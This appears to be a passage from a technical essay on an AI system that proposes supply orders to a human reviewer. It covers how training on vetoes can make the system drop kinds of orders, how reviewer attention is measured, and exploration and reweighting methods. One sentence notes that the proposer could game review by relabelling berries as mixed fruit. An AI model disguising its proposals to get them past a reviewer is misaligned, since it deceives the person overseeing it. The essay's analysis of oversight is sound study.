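More direct evidence suggests that people miss many errors in AI drafts, whatever the effect of rarity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. The 26 percent for the inattentive reviewer in the table is therefore plausible.

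Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses. In one of its studies, however, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent of cases contained one, and adding judgments did not help. This follows from how majority voting works. If three independent reviewers each miss 30 percent of bad orders, their majority misses 22 percent, but if each misses 60 percent, their majority misses 65 percent. Letting any one of the three veto an order would reduce the 65 percent to 22, but they would also veto more good orders.

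### What a run without vetoes rules out

Suppose the reviewer approves n orders in a row. If each order had a veto chance of p, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no vetoes would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest veto chance that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

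After 300 approvals in a row, the chance of a veto is probably below 1 percent. If that chance varies from order to order, the bound applies to the average. The bound for one kind of order can be much higher. If only three of the 300 orders were for fish, the bound for fish is 63 percent. The 1 percent bound also assumes that the reviewer decided on each order independently. If the reviewer approved orders in batches of fifty, there were only six decisions, and the bound rises to 39 percent.

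The formula bounds only the chance of a veto. Bounding the share of bad orders, π, also requires knowing the fraction of them the reviewer catches, c. The veto rate is at least πc, so π is at most the veto rate divided by c. If the bound on the veto rate is 1 percent, π is at most 1.1 percent when the reviewer catches 90 percent of bad orders, and at most 3.8 percent when she catches 26 percent. If she catches none, even a million approvals put no limit on π.

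When the proposer stops submitting a kind of order, n, the number of those orders submitted, stops growing. Fifty vetoes and no approvals of large berry orders put their chance of approval at the time below about 6 percent. They place no bound on that chance after the new cold room opens, because the proposer has submitted no large berry orders since then and n for that period is zero.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

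The distributor can estimate c and a by mixing in test orders whose correct verdict it already knows. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener at once if she has found it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. At the distributor, the software would have to cancel any test order that the reviewer approved, and the engineer would have to keep test orders out of the veto rate and the training data.

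Once c and a are known, rearranging the earlier formula gives the share of bad orders:

π = (veto rate − a) / (c − a).

At a veto rate of 6 percent, this estimate is 0.035/0.875 = 4 percent for the attentive reviewer in the table and 0.05/0.25 = 20 percent for the inattentive one. Twenty bad test orders would usually be enough to tell them apart, since the attentive reviewer would veto about 18 and the inattentive one about 5. The test also needs many more good orders than bad ones, because vetoes of good orders are rare but strongly affect the estimate. If the attentive reviewer vetoed 5 percent of good orders instead of 2.5, the estimate would fall from 4 percent to 1.2.

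These estimates hold only if the test orders are about as hard to judge as real bad orders. Some test orders should also have something missing, especially if the distributor uses an AI system to help review orders. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Physicians in the study of patient messages, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors.

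Test orders can improve the reviewer's attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters. They added extra trials that contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, the share of targets students found in the ordinary trials rose from 68 to 76 percent. But when people searched for two letters and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A distributor that tested its reviewer only with wrong quantities might therefore neither learn how well she catches wrong suppliers nor help her catch more of them. Her test score may also overstate how well she would do without the tests, so the distributor should keep testing for as long as it relies on the score.

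Review time is easier to record but harder to interpret. If the reviewer's typical time per order falls from forty seconds to five, she may have stopped reading, or the orders may have become simpler. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues found that people who got the extra trials took longer to report that there was no target (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76) and found more targets. In the experiment where detection rose from 68 to 76 percent, however, the time did not change. A sharp fall in review time is a reason to send more test orders, but steady times do not show that a reviewer is still attentive.

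The manager cannot detect excessive caution from any of these measurements, because they cover only what the proposer submits. To detect it, she needs the number of approved orders and the number of different kinds submitted, alongside the veto rate. GitHub's figures for Copilot allow this kind of check because they include how often suggestions appeared. The manager also needs a list of every order the model considered. If that list contains fewer difficult orders than before, the work has become easier. If the list is unchanged but the proposer submits less of it, the proposal policy has changed.

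The engineer could make a cleaner comparison by letting the original model draft the orders on randomly chosen days, without telling the reviewer which days. If the veto rate has fallen equally for both models, the cause is probably a change in the reviewer or the work; if it has fallen only for the current model, the cause is probably training. If the original model still gets approval for kinds of order that the current one never submits, the current model has probably become too cautious. This comparison can't detect excess caution about orders that the original model doesn't submit either, so somebody also has to review a sample of the withheld proposals.

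## Ways to keep learning about what is no longer proposed

The most direct way to learn about withheld orders is to ask the reviewer about some of them. Each month the distributor's engineer draws a random sample of them, asks the reviewer to judge each one, and adds the verdicts to the training table. The software places none of these orders, even if the reviewer approves them.

### Verdicts on orders that nobody will place

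Suppose the engineer starts in the month when the larger cold room opens. The proposer is withholding 250 possible orders, including 50 large berry orders. A 10 percent sample contains 25 orders, about five of them large berry orders, and the reviewer approves those.

How quickly the model's estimate rises depends on how these verdicts are weighted in training. Suppose the estimate for large berry orders is the share of approvals among the model's records of them. With five new approvals a month against fifty old vetoes, the estimate is 9 percent after the first month and takes 24 months to reach the 70 percent threshold. But each sampled order stands for ten withheld ones, so the engineer can give its record a weight of ten. The estimate then reaches 50 percent in the first month, 67 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third, when the proposer starts submitting large berry orders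 again.

In the illustrative model with 100 kinds of order, suppose the engineer retests each dropped kind with probability r per round, using ten proposals, and restores it if the reviewer vetoes three or fewer. A kind with a 20 percent veto chance passes 87.9 percent of the time. In the long run, as many of these kinds return each round as the proposer drops, so the share in use is

0.879r / (0.879r + 0.121).

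The table gives long-run averages per round. These averages leave out the tiny chance of losing a 2 percent kind when r is 0, and the net value does not subtract the reviewer's time on retests.

| r | 20% kinds in use | Extra reviews | Approvals | Vetoes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 490 | 10 | 475 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 37 | 591 | 36 | 537 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 130 | 680 | 60 | 590 |
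| 1 | 88% | 225 | 705 | 69 | 601 |

The first 37 reviews add 62 to the net value. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 1 takes about 95 more reviews and adds only 12. Recovery is slow at r = 0.1, where a wrongly dropped kind takes about eleven rounds on average to return. Even at r = 1, the proposer is missing 12 percent of the 20 percent kinds at any time, because it still uses only ten verdicts to evaluate each kind. If the engineer pooled the retests with all earlier verdicts, every acceptable kind would eventually return permanently, as long as the reviewer's standards stayed the same.

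A random sample can easily miss small groups. Chien and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves 1 percent of refused applicants at random, where a wrongly refused group makes up 1 percent of refusals. With 100 refusals per round, the lender would wait about 100 rounds for one record from that group, which would not be enough to correct the model.

The engineer could learn more from each review by choosing which orders to sample. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to collect records under one policy to estimate how well another would do. In its example, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising options were as informative as 100,000 from a uniformly random one. Similarly, the engineer can sample orders just below the threshold to find out whether a slightly bolder proposer would do better. This would not help with the berries,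 which the model rates near zero. A sensible compromise is probably to take most of the reviews from near the threshold and spread the rest over everything else.

The method also needs a list of candidate orders to sample from. A proposer that scores every possible order has one, but a language model that writes drafts directly may never generate a large berry order, so there would be no record of what it left out. The engineer would then have to get candidates elsewhere, for instance from the original model or from orders that staff placed themselves.

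### Do hypothetical verdicts match real ones?

A reviewer who knows that nothing will arrive may answer differently. She may approve an order because a mistake would have no consequences, or veto it because she has no reason to check whether the berries would fit. Neither seems obviously more likely.

The engineer can measure the difference by marking some ordinary orders as hypothetical too. If the reviewer vetoes 10 percent of real lemon orders but only 4 percent of hypothetical ones, she is too lenient with the hypothetical ones. Detecting a gap of that size reliably requires about 280 orders of each kind, which takes almost a year at 25 a month. A correction based on lemons also may not apply to berries.

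Hiding which orders are hypothetical would remove most of the problem, but a reviewer who thinks she has bought berries may turn down another supplier. The software would have to tell her right after each verdict whether the order was real, as airports do when they test screeners with fake weapons.

Orders also depend on each other. If the reviewer judges five berry orders separately, she might approve all of them, although the cold room has space for only two. The engineer should therefore show her each sampled order alongside the month's real ones.

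### Submitting doubtful orders for real

If the distributor carries out the sampled orders that the reviewer approves, it gets sales results as well as verdicts. This is exploration in the ordinary sense, and theory gives a strong reason to do some of it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a sequence of fixed thresholds can fail to reach the best policy even when that policy is itself a fixed threshold.

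The proof concerns a learner that starts out too strict and, with high probability, never accepts anyone its previous rule would have refused. Some common training methods behave this way when they make no errors on the training data, because they change a rule only in response to errors. A bank that lends only to very safe applicants may see every loan repaid. It then has no errors to learn from and stays too strict.

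More data does not solve the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues used real credit scores to simulate a bank that had 10,000 applicants and needed 70 percent of its loans repaid. If the bank first lent only to people with scores above about 650, the rule it learned from their repayments was essentially useless. If it started more leniently, it could learn a nearly optimal rule.

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend giving every case some chance of acceptance. The choice need not be random, and accepting every hundredth case that would otherwise be refused would also work. One of their policies always accepts cases with good scores and accepts the others with a probability that falls as the score gets worse. They tested such policies on records of offenders in Florida, where the policy decided whether to release someone and the label was whether that person was rearrested. A fixed threshold did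 slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies had the higher average benefit, counted from the first round and including the losses from exploring. The simulation treats the records as the truth, although they are probably missing some labels too.

Exploring in proportion to the score corrects confident mistakes slowly. If the proposer submitted each doubtful order with a probability equal to its estimated chance of approval, and that estimate was 0.1 percent for large berry orders, then with fifty such orders a month it would submit about one every twenty months.

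Another approach is to explore where data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues, who showed in their work on one-sided learning how plain retraining can fail, add to each estimate a margin that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, and accept a case if the total clears the cutoff. In theory, this method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the average loss per round down to ε. Their guarantee for a learner that explores only at the start requires a number proportional to 1/ε³.

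In a simple version for the 100 kinds of order, the margin is 1/√n after n verdicts, and the proposer drops a kind only if its approval share plus the margin falls below 60 percent. After ten verdicts the margin is 0.32, so a kind that the reviewer vetoes 20 percent of the time would need at least eight vetoes in ten to be at risk, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000. The ratchet practically disappears, but the reviewer sees the kinds vetoed 60 percent of the time for about three rounds instead of one. The margin would not bring back the berries, because fifty straight vetoes leave little uncertainty if standards never change.

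A system can also limit the losses it risks by exploring. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, criticise methods that accept everyone in the early rounds, since few banks would tolerate a year of huge losses to collect data. Their method explores in every round but limits the expected share of accepted cases that turn out badly. On two public datasets, one about income and one about credit, it found more of the good cases in every group with only a small loss of utility.

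For the distributor, the equivalent would be a cap on the veto rate. With a cap of 10 percent and 750 ordinary orders, 30 of them vetoed, the proposer can add 90 exploratory orders if the reviewer vetoes 60 percent of those, or 50 if she vetoes them all. If a manager insists on a veto rate of 4 percent, the proposer can't add any, because the ordinary orders already reach that rate.

### Random approval, recourse and the ethical objection

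A lender that explores has to approve people it expects to default. Chien and colleagues point out that such loans can damage these people's credit records, and that applicants may take the offer as a sign that the bank thinks they can repay. Exploration also treats identical applicants differently, which may be unlawful in some settings. Kilbertus and colleagues note that full randomization in criminal justice would mean releasing defendants by coin flip.

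Chien and colleagues compared random approval with recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to be accepted. They simulated twelve rounds with 100 new applicants each. The lender either approved 1 percent of refused applicants at random, gave recourse, or did both. The table shows what share of the wrongly excluded group the lender approved in two of their settings. In the first, the suggested changes make people more likely to repay, while in the second they only improve the score.

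| Method | Changes improve repayment | Changes only improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Random approval | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| Both | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Group never excluded | 58.6% | 65.5% |

The comparison favours recourse, because every refused applicant followed the advice before reapplying, while random approval reached only one in a hundred. Recourse failed completely when the researchers reduced how far applicants could change one feature, because nobody could then change enough to be accepted. Random approval eventually reaches every kind of applicant, including those who cannot change enough.

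They also tried favouring the refused applicants with the lowest scores. In the first setting, this raised the group's approval rate from 14.6 to 21.3 percent. In another, where the group's true prospects were closer to the cutoff, it lowered the rate from 12.3 to 1.2 percent. An engineer who doesn't know how wrong the model is should probably sample evenly.

The proposer can look for the smallest change that would bring a withheld order above the threshold. For example, it might reduce an order for twenty crates of berries to eight. If the reviewer approves eight, the proposer can try ten the next month and keep increasing the quantity gradually. This fails if no smaller order would clear the threshold, and it can turn into gaming if the proposer merely relabels the berries as mixed fruit.

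The ethical objection is much weaker against a proposer, because the reviewer still decides whether to approve an exploratory proposal. Under verdict-only review, even an approved order has no effect beyond taking up the reviewer's time. A bank can't give the same answer, because it needs to learn whether borrowers repay, not just what a loan officer would decide.

Live exploration is less safe when the reviewer is careless. If the proposer submits 20 extra bad orders, the attentive reviewer from the earlier example lets 2 through, while the inattentive one lets through about 15. A distributor should measure how well its reviewer catches bad orders before exploring with real orders.

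### Live tests on video platforms

The best field evidence on exploration comes from recommender systems. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), all at Google or Google DeepMind, report several experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. They note that ordinary tests, which give some users an exploring recommender and others the usual one, often show no benefit or even a loss because both recommenders train on the same pooled data. Both groups therefore benefit from what the system learns by exploring, but only the users given the exploring recommender bear its downsides.

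Su and colleagues ran the closest available test of whether exploration improves later models. They trained one model on data from an exploring recommender and another on data from a non-exploring one, then used both in the same non-exploring system so that only the training data differed. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

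Another experiment split both users and videos into two halves and, in one half, reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once enough people had responded well to it. In the week after videos left the slots, more than twice as many passed 100 further positive responses as in the other half. Over three months, the number passing thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million rose by about 50 percent, so the slots also helped the system find future hits. A month-long test in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) likewise found that a dedicated slot widened the range of videos people saw, with only a minor effect on short-term engagement.

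These platforms mostly explored items they knew little about. The distributor wants to revisit orders that a reviewer has already refused, so more of its exploration will fail. It also has one reviewer instead of billions of users. But the engineer can still use the design of the first experiment. To find out whether exploratory verdicts are worth collecting, the engineer can train one model with them and one without, then compare both on the same live orders.

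### Weighting the verdicts that exist

The remaining methods change how the engineer uses verdicts instead of collecting more of them. Inverse-probability weighting, which corrected the simulated patrol records, weights each verdict by 1 divided by the chance that the proposer submitted the order. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) applies a similar method to people's judgments of AI outputs. It shows that the estimates are right on average and require no model of how people judge, but vary widely when the old and new policies differ a lot.

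Suppose 1,000 possible orders of one kind come up, the reviewer would approve 800 of them, and the proposer submits each one with probability p. The engineer adds up the weights of the approved orders to estimate how many of the 1,000 the reviewer would approve. If each order has an independent 80 percent chance of approval, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(1,000 × (0.8/p − 0.64)).

| Chance of submission, p | Weight per verdict | Expected verdicts | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
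|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 13 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 800 | 31 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 800 | 86 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 800 | 282 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 894 |
| 0% | Undefined | 0 | None | None |

At p = 0.1 percent, the estimate is 0 about 45 percent of the time and 1,000 or more otherwise. It is correct on average but varies too much to be useful in any single month.

A common remedy for huge weights is to cap them. *Double Clipping* (2023) notes that too much randomness makes a product worse for its users, while too little occasionally produces huge weights. With a cap of 20, the standard deviation of the estimate at p = 1 percent falls from 282 to 56, but its average falls from 800 to 160. For a proposer, an underestimate is a worse error than an overestimate because it makes rarely submitted orders look less valuable than they are.

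Capping the weights does not help when p, the probability of being proposed, is zero. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) notes that p is zero for everything a fixed rule turns down. If a proposer uses a fixed threshold, every order in its log has p = 1, so weighting changes nothing.

Combining records from several past policies can give outdated verdicts too much weight. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an estimator that divides by the average chance of submission across all the policies that produced the data. The original proposer submitted every large berry order in month 1, and later versions submitted none. Over twelve months of similar size, the average chance is 1/12, so the estimator no longer has to divide by zero. But each of the fifty vetoes now has a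 weight of 12, so together they count as 600. The calculation assumes that the reviewer would have given the same verdicts all year, which stopped being true when the cold room opened.

### How long to keep old vetoes

A proposer that learns from old vetoes stops submitting the same bad orders, but it can also keep applying a standard that the reviewer has abandoned.

Kilbertus and colleagues compared two versions of their learning method, one using only the latest round's data and the other using all the data collected so far. They suggest that, when combining several past policies, it is better to favour recent ones that resemble the current one. This reduces noise, but it would also favour the distributor's policies that submitted no berries.

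A better rule for a proposer is to let new verdicts replace old ones. Suppose the engineer keeps the latest twenty verdicts on each kind of order and sends the reviewer five withheld berry orders a month. After the cold room opens, the share of approvals rises from 0 to 25, 50 and then 75 percent, so the berries return in the third month without any special weights. If the cold room never grows, the new verdicts are also vetoes and the share stays at 0. If the sampling stops, the old vetoes remain in place.

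Deleting vetoes after a fixed time is simpler. If the engineer deletes them once a year and the cold room is still small, the reviewer has to veto about fifty berry orders in the following month. The monthly sample takes similar effort, about sixty berry reviews a year, but it reveals a change within a few months, while yearly deletion may take almost twelve. The engineer can reduce the reviewing after a deletion by submitting a handful of the orders first.

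If the log also records the reason for each veto, the engineer can delete only the "no cold storage" rows when the new room opens. This works only if someone notices that the reason no longer applies and the reviewer gave the real reason.

### Robust retraining

Valdrighi and colleagues offer a way to train on cases without labels. For each refused applicant, the lender specifies an interval from l to u that should contain the true chance of repayment. If it knows nothing, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay and ℓ₀ the loss if not. The unknown label's contribution to the training loss is then

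ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

This is at least the true expected loss for any chance of repayment in the interval, so training to reduce it guards against the worst case. The ordinary loss still applies to accepted applicants.

In the earlier example of the bank whose applicants would all repay, plain retraining took θ to 5 and put the chance of repayment at 0.7 percent for the 90 percent of applicants who were refused. Robust retraining with intervals from 0 to 1 takes θ to 0.105 and puts that chance at 47 percent. The bank still refuses them, but they are now just below its threshold of 50 percent. A little outside knowledge can be enough to break the loop. If the bank knew that at least 20 percent of the refused applicants would repay, the intervals would run from 0.2 to 1, θ would go to 0 and the bank would lend to everyone.

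Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. For a logistic regression whose feature vectors have length at most R and whose loss has curvature of at least γ, one round of robust retraining ends within

κ = (R/γ) × (share refused) × (average interval width among the refused)

of the model that full labels would have produced. If the convergence ratio εβ/γ from the 2020 theorem is below 1, the long-run distance from the stable model is at most κ/(1 − εβ/γ). With R/γ = 10, a quarter of applicants refused, intervals 0.1 wide and a ratio of 0.5, the limit is 0.5. With intervals from 0 to 1, it is 5. The theorem doesn't show that robust retraining settles down, only that it stays within this distance.

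Narrow intervals are therefore very important. The lender can derive them from similar applicants it has accepted, if it knows how much the chance of repayment can change with the distance between applicants. In the simulated lending experiment, that chance changed by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance, so if an accepted applicant has a 40 percent chance, someone one unit away must have between 25 and 55 percent. Over 400 rounds, the average interval narrowed to a width of about 8 percentage points, and the robust model ended 0.212 from the stable one, closer than any other method without full labels.

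The researchers also gave the lender the wrong figure for how quickly the chance could change. Overstating it by half increased the final distance to 0.282. Understating it by half reduced the distance to 0.159, but the intervals might then exclude the true value and the guarantee might fail. The loss was 0.336 every time, so a rough figure was good enough in this simulation.

The assumption of gradual change might not hold for a proposer. The reviewer may approve eight crates of berries but refuse twenty because twenty don't fit. The intervals also rely on old verdicts remaining valid. Fifty vetoes would give large berry orders a narrow interval near zero that would remain after the new cold room opened.

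A lender with a fixed threshold also cannot work out from accepted applicants alone how quickly the chance of repayment changes among the people it refuses. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate from a small set of applicants the lender had accepted at random. The distributor's engineer could get the same information from the reviewer's verdicts on a sample of withheld orders.
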